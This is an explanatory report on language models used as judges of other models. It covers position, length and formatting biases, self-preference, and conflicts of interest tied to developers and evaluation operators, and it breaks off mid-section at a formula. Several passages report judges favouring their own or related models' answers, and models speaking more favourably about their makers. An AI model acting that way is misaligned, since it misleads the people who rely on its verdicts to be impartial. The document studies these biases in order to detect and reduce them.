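# Bias and conflicts of interest in large language models used as evaluators

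## How language models are used to evaluate other models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce more text. Much of what they are asked to write has no single right answer. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no simple rule can score a travel blog post or advice about a mortgage. Researchers used to pay people to read such answers and rate them. Now they often use another language model, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that does the rating is the judge, and a model whose answers it rates is a candidate.

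The same model can be both judge and candidate. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, GPT-5.1 both wrote and graded the answers. The reliability of such a grade depends partly on errors that any judge makes, regardless of the answer's source, and partly on the relationship between judge and candidate.

A model's developer is the organisation that trained it, and a model family is a line of models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen models. The operator is whoever runs the evaluation and chooses the judges, and may also be the developer of one of the candidates. Some operators use a panel of several judges and combine their verdicts on the same answers, for example by majority vote. To check a judge, an operator compares its verdicts with gold labels, which are verdicts the operator treats as correct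 because human experts gave them or because a program can verify the answer. The likelihood of a text is the probability that a model assigns to it, and text with a high likelihood is familiar to the model.

### What a judge receives and returns

In *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the practice, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the process as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ receives $n$ candidate answers, along with the question and some instructions, and returns a result $R$.

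A model acting as a judge usually gives a single answer a score, say from 1 to 10. If it is shown two answers, it picks the better one or declares a tie, and if it is shown more, it can rank them. The other common format is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about a single answer, such as whether a reply to a patient with chest pain tells them to call an ambulance. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that model graders in health settings now work from criteria written by experts.

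Scoring each answer separately costs less than comparing every pair, because twenty candidates need only 20 scores per question but form 190 pairs. However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warns that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to change more than pairwise choices when the judge changes.

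A pairwise prompt can be short: "Read the question and the two answers. Decide which answer helps the user more. Reply A, B or tie, and give your reason." Zheng and colleagues give a real example in which a user asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Answer A, from the early model LLaMA-13B, repeated a phrase about the money supply three times. Answer B, from Vicuna-13B, explained the effect on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4, the judge, called answer A repetitive and preferred answer B as "more helpful, relevant, and detailed".

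### Why judges replaced human raters

In 2023, the existing automatic alternatives to human rating were poor. They counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, which is of little use when a good answer can take many forms. Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They wrote 80 two-part questions, now known as MT-Bench, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes on which answer was better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. When GPT-4 and a human voter both picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human voters. When voters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

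The 85% figure did a lot to establish the practice, but it flatters the judge. It leaves out ties, and it leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed. With those counted as ties, agreement on the first-turn answers falls to 66%, against 63% between humans and 33% for random voting. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers and make a related complaint. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

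$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. They find that a judge with a reported 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, since 85% agreement on an evenly split two-way choice gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which their raw figure also omits. The older numbers are consistent with this, since 66% agreement on a three-way choice gives a kappa of about 0.49. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for agreement between the human voters in 2023. GPT-4 therefore did match the level of agreement between people, which was itself only moderate.

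Language models are cheaper and faster than human judges, and their use as judges has spread well beyond chatbot benchmarks. Li and colleagues describe developers who use them to label and filter training data for new models, and safety teams who use them to decide whether a response is harmful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of political censorship in Chinese image-reading models, used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 21,708 responses under a fixed rubric. GPT-5.5 then labeled all of them again as a check, which few teams could pay people to do.

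The choice of judge shows most plainly in leaderboards, which rank models against each other. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges on 4,000 head-to-head comparisons of nine systems, which humans had already voted on. The published rank correlations imply that two judges ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, two others differed on 6 pairs, and the last on 15. Price was not a reliable guide to agreement with the human votes, which the cheap judges Haiku and Flash-Lite followed more closely than two larger models from Anthropic. In data science, *DSArena* (2026) likewise found only weak to moderate correlation between human and judge rankings. The judges gave more weight than the humans to statistical justification and less to clear presentation.

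### Position, length and formatting

When a language model compares two answers, the order in which they appear can change its verdict. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and the first version of Claude in 24%. Most of the reversals favoured whichever answer came first.

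Later judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate differs from one half, and found a difference of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) gave four small open models the same 100 pairs twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so random variation between runs does not explain the effect.

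The most direct comparison of position with other errors comes from Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Soumik's study, which covers five judges and nine strategies for correcting them. The tests date from April to June 2025, so the judges are a generation or more behind current models. Soumik built pairs of answers that differ in one respect only, so that a fair judge should call a tie, and defined a bias score as

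$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers the other})$$

The target is the longer answer, the formatted answer or the answer shown first. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference for or against the target.

No judge scored above 0.04 for position bias, which Soumik calls negligible. That seems too generous, because the test used pairs of identical answers, and a judge that detects this will call a tie, as even the judges of 2023 did. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed Soumik's test but scored 0.125 in the audit by Norman and colleagues, which used pairs of different answers. Soumik's own data also suggest that the bias is not negligible. When Flash judged 400 ordinary pairs in both orders, and every contradiction counted as a tie, its ties rose from 17 to 51.

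Length bias is harder to identify because longer answers are often better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. Soumik compared 50 short answers, averaging 64 words, with expansions that averaged 178 words but added no new facts. Three judges leaned towards the expansions, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter text. As a control, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time, so they can recognise a more complete answer. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, including Llama 3.3-70B, which showed the strongest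 preference for padding in Soumik's test. However, Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in many ways at once, so a preference for padding could easily go unnoticed.

Formatting had the largest effect. Soumik presented the same content both as plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. The table shows the scores for formatting and length, and each judge's agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons before and after the correction that performed best on that benchmark.

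| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards longer answer | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Markdown may simply be easier to read. Soumik checked this with two human readers on 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This is a weak control because there were only two readers and one of them was Soumik. The preference was also strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where structure tends to help readers more, and weakest for creative writing, where it tends to help less. Some of the +0.76 may therefore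 be sound judgment, though probably not most of it.

Koo, Jung, Wu and Kim, a group from Yonsei University and Microsoft, reached a similar result with a different method in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which Jung lists as a NeurIPS 2026 paper. They collected cases in which judges contradicted human raters and looked for features that could explain the mismatch, rather than starting from a list of suspected biases. Then they took cases in which judge and humans agreed, rewrote an answer to add one such feature, and recorded whether the verdict flipped. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the search drew on 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch. Recasting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average, and 39.4% for GPT-4o. A more professional tone reversed 15.4%, and technical jargon 8.3%. GPT-4o looked nearly immune to formatting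 in Soumik's test, but a rewrite into a "comprehensive" list may change more than the layout, which could account for some of the difference.

Correction helps some judges but not others. Under the strategy in the table's last column, the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria before it decides. The prompt is run with the answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Agreement rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remain significant after Soumik's adjustment for testing many combinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no measurable gain. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the same strategy cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because ties replaced correct verdicts. The correction that raised Claude's agreement most also increased its bias toward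 markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73. According to EconoTimes, the regression method in *Auditing the Judge*, which estimates the effect of each feature and subtracts it, undid about 31.8% of the bias-driven reversals.

### Errors that depend on the author

Google's guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises, puts these errors in one list with another: judges may give higher marks to their own answers and to those of related models. This last error behaves differently from the rest. Suppose a judge scores many answers from candidate $i$. The average score is roughly

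$$\bar{s}_i = q_i + b_i + \bar{\varepsilon}_i$$

where $q_i$ is the true quality, $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ is the average of errors that vary from answer to answer, and $b_i$ is an error that attaches to this candidate every time. The varying part shrinks as the number of answers grows. The fixed part stays, and it distorts a ranking whenever it differs between candidates.

Position bias mostly varies between comparisons, because the operator can show each candidate first in half of them. Judges can often disagree on individual verdicts and still produce similar rankings. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges agreed on individual comparisons with a kappa of only 0.29 to 0.52, but ranked the candidates in broadly the same order. Length and formatting biases are harder to classify. A candidate that always writes in bullet points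 has an advantage in every comparison, but any rival can gain the same advantage by writing the same way, and the operator can see the bullet points and remove them.

Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's favour towards a particular author. The team that used GPT-5.1 as both writer and judge swapped the order, but GPT-5.1 was grading its own text both times. Any such favour should largely cancel if GPT-5.1 wrote all the answers being compared, but not if another developer's model wrote some of them. Suppose two candidates are equally good, and the judge's favour adds five percentage points to the win rate of one. After 100 comparisons, its win rate would be about 55%, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, the margin would shrink to half a point, giving the operator strong statistical grounds to name that candidate the winner. The verdicts alone would not show whether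 its lead came from better answers or the judge's favour.

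## Bias and conflict of interest are different things

An operator can test a judge for bias by comparing its verdicts with gold labels or with other judges' verdicts. The operator can identify a conflict of interest before the judge returns any verdicts, by checking who built the judge and who built the candidates.

### The two definitions

Bias is a property of verdicts. Let $s_j(a)$ be the score that judge $j$ gives to answer $a$, and $q(a)$ the true quality of that answer on the same scale. The judge's bias on candidate $i$ is the average difference between them over that candidate's answers:

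$$b_{ji} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_j(a) - q(a) \mid a \text{ written by } i\right], \qquad d_{ji} = b_{ji} - \bar{b}_j$$

Here $\bar{b}_j$ is the judge's average bias over all candidates (its general leniency), and $d_{ji}$ is the part specific to one candidate, which can distort a ranking.

The value of $d_{ji}$ can't be determined from a judge's specification, and it is easy to misestimate even with plenty of data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge answers from all four. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi not at all (−0.004), largely because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the extra support for a judge's own family was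 0.076 for both Qwen and Yi.

A conflict of interest is a property of relationships, and the standard account comes from medicine. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes the ethicist Dennis Thompson's 1993 definition. Thompson distinguishes a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from a secondary interest, such as money. He defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by the secondary one.

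In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine changed the wording slightly in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, saying that the circumstances create "a risk" of undue influence. This wording suits this report better because a risk may come to nothing. The committee states that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. If the interest does distort a decision, the committee treats that as a different kind of offence, such as malpractice or scientific misconduct. Secondary interests include career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends or students, and the committee regards most of them as legitimate. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to count.

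For a judge and a candidate, one can state the risk more exactly. Let $R$ be a relationship between them that the operator can know in advance, and $t$ the smallest bias that would matter for the evaluation. The relationship is a conflict of interest if

$$P\left(|d_{ji}| > t \mid R\right) > P\left(|d_{ji}| > t \mid \text{no relationship}\right)$$

by more than the operator should accept. The committee would resist putting a number on "undue", which it considers a matter of judgment in each context. With models, though, researchers can at least estimate both sides of the inequality by testing many related and unrelated pairs.

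### Rules for human evaluators

The US Interior Department applies the idea to people who assess bids for its contracts. Its rule on *Technical evaluators and advisors* requires each evaluator to sign a conflict of interest certificate on appointment. Someone with a potential conflict may not assess a bid until they have resolved it with an ethics counsellor. The rule's examples include shares in a bidding firm, a job there within the past 12 months, unvested pension rights from an earlier job, and a close relative on its payroll. An official can check all of these before anyone reads the bid.

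The National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, also defines conflicts in advance. According to elmerdata's blog post *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, the agency's categories cover shared institutions, recent co-authorship and advising relationships, and it checks for them administratively instead of relying on reviewers' consciences. A report by the Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) offers journals a similar list, which includes doctoral supervisors and their former students, as well as co-authors from the past five years.

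Professionals often object to such rules and ask others to judge their decisions, not their finances. The National Academies committee replies that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a decision was sound, that experts may find out too late, and that many decisions are close calls. An inquiry into motives would be intrusive and would rarely be conclusive.

Only part of the committee's reply applies to language models. An operator can run a model judge on thousands of test cases without invading anyone's privacy, then reword the answers and run it again. Where gold labels exist, it is reasonable to ask people to look at the judge's decisions. But operators mostly use a model because gold labels are scarce, and in those cases the reply still applies.

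When every judge who could hear a case has a conflict of interest, American courts follow the rule of necessity, which allows a conflicted judge to hear it. As elmerdata notes, written reasons and a way to have the decision reviewed then matter even more.

### Can a model have a conflict of interest?

A language model gains nothing from its verdicts. It owns no shares in a candidate's developer and has no career that a candidate could advance, so it seems to lack the secondary interest that the definition requires. The AIS report gives this argument some support, since it holds that a conflict "occurs in someone's mind", either the conflicted person's or that of an observer who suspects a conflict. On that view, a judge without a mind could at most appear to have a conflict.

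The AIS view is hard to reconcile with conflict-of-interest rules, including the association's own. An evaluator who has forgotten that she owns shares in a bidder still has a conflict under the Interior Department's rule. The AIS list of warning signs is mostly external facts such as co-authorship. The National Academies committee rejects the distinction between actual and perceived conflicts because that distinction implies that a conflict isn't real until someone gives in to it.

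A model's developer may have an interest in the result even if the model has none. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, makes this argument about AI assistants. The developer has a conflict because it controls how its assistant behaves and also profits when users stay engaged. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. Correcting an assistant's behaviour can therefore leave the conflict intact, since the developer still has the interest when it makes every later decision. Likewise, a developer that removes favouritism from one version of a judge can still have a conflict when it trains the next. Lange's full argument depends on users who come to rely on an assistant over months, so it does not fit a one-off grading job, but it correctly identifies the interest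 as the developer's.

A developer's interest in the result cannot explain every case of bias. Suppose a university group downloads one Qwen model and uses it to judge another. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, might like the result, but it takes no part in the evaluation and may never hear of it. Any favouritism must come from the judge model itself, perhaps because text from its own family is familiar to it.

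A conflict of interest depends on risk, not motive. Elmerdata describes an AI interviewer that screens job applicants whose hiring could affect whether the employer keeps using the system. In this account, the conflict comes from the arrangement, whatever the model wants. Some researchers already use the term this way. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values shape their answers, the instructions to a grading model describe the model under test as having a potential conflict of interest because the forecasting question concerns the company that made the tested model.

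The definition of a conflict of interest has to require a relationship with a particular party. Any known weakness in a judge creates a risk of error, so a definition based on risk alone would include a preference for markdown. "Interest" is still a loose word for the Qwen case, which can arise without anyone wanting anything. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "relatedness" instead, which is more accurate but loses the link to the rules for people. That link is worth keeping because a journal that bars a supervisor from reviewing a former student is probably concerned about shared habits of thought as well as loyalty, and does not try to separate them.

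### Judge, developer and operator

The judge model, its developer or the operator can have a conflict of interest. Replacing the judge addresses only the conflicts that came with that judge.

The model itself has a conflict of interest when it judges another model trained on its output. GPT-4 was in this position when it compared the two answers about the Federal Reserve. One came from Vicuna, which Li, Sun and colleagues class as a student of GPT-4, meaning a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 had no such tie to the other model. Its verdict was probably still right, because the other model's answer kept repeating itself.

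A developer has a commercial interest in its own reputation, and Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models act in line with that interest. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each response was. A score of 0 means that a model treats its maker like any other company, and a score of 1 means that it is entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about the rest. Models from xAI scored 0.15. Those from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI also treated their makers more favourably, and the evidence was strong for all four companies ($p < 10^{-5}$). The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

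All seven companies have a reputation to protect, so they all have the same kind of conflict of interest, but only four companies' models showed the bias. The study does not show whether those four companies intended it, or whether the same models would favour related models when grading answers, which is a different task. The method has a small conflict of its own, because Finke and Casper used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to rate how damaging each story was, including the stories about Google. Readers can see this conflict in the description of the method, but finding out whether it skewed the selection of stories would take a separate test.

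The operator chooses the judge, writes the questions and decides what to publish. Some operators also take money from the developers they rank. Scale AI, for instance, runs the SEAL leaderboards and has sold data services to developers such as OpenAI and Cohere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post on private evaluation, argues that such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its clients. Even if the company acts in good faith, its evaluations could be biased, because the annotators who write a client's training data may later grade that client's model.

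The post supports this with a simulation in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the annotators of two companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two trained models on 805 questions. GPT-4o gave 407 votes to the model trained on its own answers and 396 to the other. Claude chose the model trained on its own answers by 489 to 314. The post reports a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both percentages come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals, so the difference between them does not reflect how the two judges evaluate, as the post suggests it may. The judges disagreed in the direction the conflict would predict, but comparing only two judges cannot show which of them is biased, and neither can fully stand in for human annotators.

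Arena, which began in 2023 as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, is a harder case. Its rankings are based on public votes, so no employee decides which answer wins. But Arena sells detailed evaluations to developers and other companies, a service with annualised revenue of $100 million, according to Constantin in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In its funding announcement, Arena said that the world needs a neutral third party and that it has begun to fill that role.

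An operator's conflict of interest can do harm even when the votes are honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that dependence on developers' money erodes an evaluator's usefulness, and cites Meta's private testing of 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the best score will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true level. A developer that is allowed to publish only its best score therefore gains a lead even if no vote is biased, and no test of the judges would detect it.

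Conflicts of interest have long been a problem in financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They list similar ties that AI assessors can have, such as reliance on one client, shares in a developer, and the prospect of a job there. US securities rules now define which relationships impair an auditor's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that AI evaluators likewise avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payment that depends on the result.

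Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million for a large company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so their pay would not depend on a particular verdict, though they would still depend on the industry as a whole. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers financial conflicts manageable through disclosure and recusal, but political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. ISED's Canadian guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to flag any potential conflict, without limiting this to financial ones.

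### Grading the relationships

The National Academies committee treats conflicts of interest as varying in severity. Conflicts involving a judge and a candidate rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

| Relationship | Example | How an operator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-5.1 grades its own answers | Compare the model names |
| Same family | DeepSeek v3.2 grades DeepSeek R1 | Compare developers and product lines |
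| Candidate trained on the judge's output | GPT-4 grades Vicuna | Read the training details, if the developer publishes them |
| Shared training data | Two developers use the same set of synthetic answers | Seldom possible from public information |
| Commercial tie between companies | The judge's developer owns shares in the candidate's developer | Check company filings and news reports |

The order of the second and third rows is uncertain. Li, Sun and colleagues trained small student models on text from one model and had related models judge them. Their score measures how far a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate over two judges. When the judge had written the training text, the score was 23.6%. It was 19.3% to 22.3% when the text came from a model that had learned from the judge's output. When the text came from another model in the judge's family, the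 score fell to 8.9%, or to 2.8% if the judge belonged to an older series.

Training directly on the judge's output therefore mattered more than a shared brand. This does not settle the order in the table, because no student in the experiment belonged to the judge's own family, but it gives operators good reason to take such training as seriously as family membership, even though the training is much harder to discover. The favour grew with the share of training text that came from the related model, and the researchers found no threshold below which it vanished.

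Shared training data is an awkward category because most large models have learned from much of the same web text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they reasoned independently, or because they saw the same benchmark questions or inherited habits from a common training process. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. A tie this common is a reason to trust agreement between models less, but it helps little in choosing among judges. Elmerdata makes the same point about recusal, which works only if some members of the pool don't have the conflict.

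Severity also depends on the job. The committee asks how much discretion the evaluator has and how far the consequences reach. A judge has little room for favouritism when it checks whether a medical reply mentions an ambulance, and much more when it chooses the better of two essays. The leakage experiments fit this pattern: favouritism was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming. A same-family judge may be tolerable for sorting drafts inside a company and unacceptable for a public leaderboard that guides purchases.

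### Hard cases

Soumik measured a preference for markdown in Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a bias without a conflict of interest, because it does not depend on who built the candidate. The same is true of the order effect in Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Awuni and colleagues found that the Gemma judge named a different winner in 78.8% of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. But a general preference for markdown helps the judge's own family if models in that family use markdown more than competing models do. An operator who knows about the relationship then has a reason to check for this effect.

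In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek v3.2 graded several models, including its relative DeepSeek R1. It gave outputs from every model family scores about 0.12 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash gave them, and the gap varied only between 0.11 and 0.13. DeepSeek v3.2 was therefore a more lenient judge than Gemini, but it showed no detectable extra favour for R1. It still had a conflict of interest, because both models come from the same developer. The test covers only one task and one comparison judge, and it would miss any preferences that Gemini happened to share with DeepSeek. A new version of either model would need a new test.

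Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can modify the model. Suppose a competitor downloads Qwen, fine-tunes it into a judge, and uses it to compare Qwen with the competitor's own model. The judge may favour Qwen because it was built from Qwen, but it may also favour the competitor's model because the competitor controlled the fine-tuning. These risks may not cancel out, so both should be recorded. Lange leaves open who bears the duties when others fine-tune an open model, but also holds that duties fall on whoever has control, which would point to the competitor here. A rule based only on the name of the judge's developer would bar the judge from scoring the competitor's model but allow it to score Qwen.

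A judge that is unfairly harsh on its own answers has both a conflict of interest and a bias, but the bias runs against the candidate one would expect it to favour. The inequality above uses the absolute value of $d_{ji}$ because unfair harshness distorts a ranking as much as unfair favour does, and it helps every competitor. Low scores for its own work are not enough to show this bias, though. In the DeepSeek study, R1 seems to have graded 41 of its own outputs slightly lower than two of three other judges did, although the published figures for these comparisons are not fully consistent. R1 may be strict with everyone, and checking this would also require its scores for other models' outputs.

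### Deciding who may judge

*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models without gold labels, excludes every judge from the same vendor as the candidate being scored. A judge's preference within its own family therefore cannot affect the result, whatever its size or direction. The rule depends only on which vendor made each model, so it takes little effort to apply and works on the day a model comes out. However, it would also have excluded DeepSeek v3.2 as a judge of R1, where nobody could detect any favouritism, and it does not address biases unrelated to vendor, such as a judge's preference for bullet points.

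An operator could instead admit each judge until a test shows that it is biased. A suitable test would catch the bullet-point bias, but testing requires gold labels or enough unrelated judges for each new task. This policy also puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a bias. That is a problem because a bias too small to detect in a few hundred comparisons can still reverse the order of two close candidates, and readers of a ranking can't check for it themselves.

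Knowing the conflicts of interest makes the search for bias more reliable. With 20 judges and 20 candidates, there are 400 pairings. Even if no judge favoured anyone, testing each pairing at the usual 5% level would produce about 20 false positives. An operator who lists the related pairings beforehand can focus the tests on those, and can check any surprising result between unrelated models on fresh data.

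## Self-preference and the problem of telling it from quality

The simplest way to look for self-preference is to count how often a judge picks its own answer, but this fails because a good model's answers should win most of the time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. The other judges also put Opus's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom, so the count alone exaggerates Opus's bias. It also makes Qwen look too hard on itself, when both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

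Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's. Let $\delta$ be the true difference in quality and $b$ the extra favour that the judge gives to its own answer. The probability that it picks its own answer is

$$P = \sigma(\delta + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. If $\delta = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the judge picks its own answer 75% of the time and is right to do so. If $\delta = 0$ and $b = 1.1$, the figure is also 75%, and the whole lead is favouritism. To separate the two, a researcher needs outside evidence about quality, or a comparison in which quality cancels out.

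### Checking the judge against a trusted verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues subtract the win rate that the judge's answers deserve according to gold labels:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

The name stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, and a positive score indicates self-preference. The gold labels came from a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are unrelated to the judges under test. Most of the reported results use 500 questions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to chatbots.

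The correction can reverse the conclusion about whether a judge favours its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, underrated its answers. It picked them over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the gold labels gave them a win rate of 54.5%. Without the gold labels, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly, because Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Small models had much higher self-preference scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7%, against 2.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, with 14 billion. The researchers concluded that larger models make fairer judges.

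Self-preference seems to depend partly on wording. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, the score fell from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the content stayed much the same.

The gold labels are a weak point because they also come from language models. Human annotators agreed with them on 74 of 100 pairs. The overall win rates were still similar, 66% under the gold labels and 63% under the human ones, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Disagreements may not cancel out for every pair of models. The score would also miss any preference that the gold judges share with the judge being tested.

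The score also depends on how closely the judge and its rival are matched in quality. A favour of $b = 0.4$ adds about 10 percentage points to a judge's win rate against an equal rival, but only about 2 points when its answers would win 5% of the time on quality alone. Two judges with the same favour can therefore have very different scores.

Questions with checkable answers remove the need for gold judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, short programming tasks and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and calculated two proportions:

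$$L = P(\text{own answer right} \mid \text{judge picks it})$$

$$H = P(\text{judge picks own answer} \mid \text{own wrong, rival's right})$$

$L$ measures deserved self-preference, and $H$ measures the harmful kind. On the maths problems, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to a correct answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it picked its own 86% of the time. Stronger models were more accurate judges overall and gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give a wrong answer in maths or general knowledge, they were more likely than weaker models to choose it.

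A high $L$ is weak evidence that a judge is fair, because a judge that always picked its own answer would still have an $L$ of 90% if it had the correct answer in 90% of the pairs. $H$ does not have this flaw, but it covers only questions that the judge itself got wrong. A model that has made a mistake in a calculation will often repeat it when checking the work, and will then prefer the wrong result no matter who wrote it.

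### When poor judgment looks like favouritism

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turn this point into a general objection. Judges err more on questions that they can't answer themselves. If one of the two answers is the judge's own, such an error looks like self-preference, even if the judge would have made the same error about another model's answer. They test for this in five steps:

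1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer lost to a rival's, according to an answer key or gold labels.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival.
4. Put each of these answers in place of the judge's own, and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
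5. Subtract the average from step 4 from the probability in step 2.

In symbols, the result for question $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - \bar{p}_{\text{other}}(x)$$

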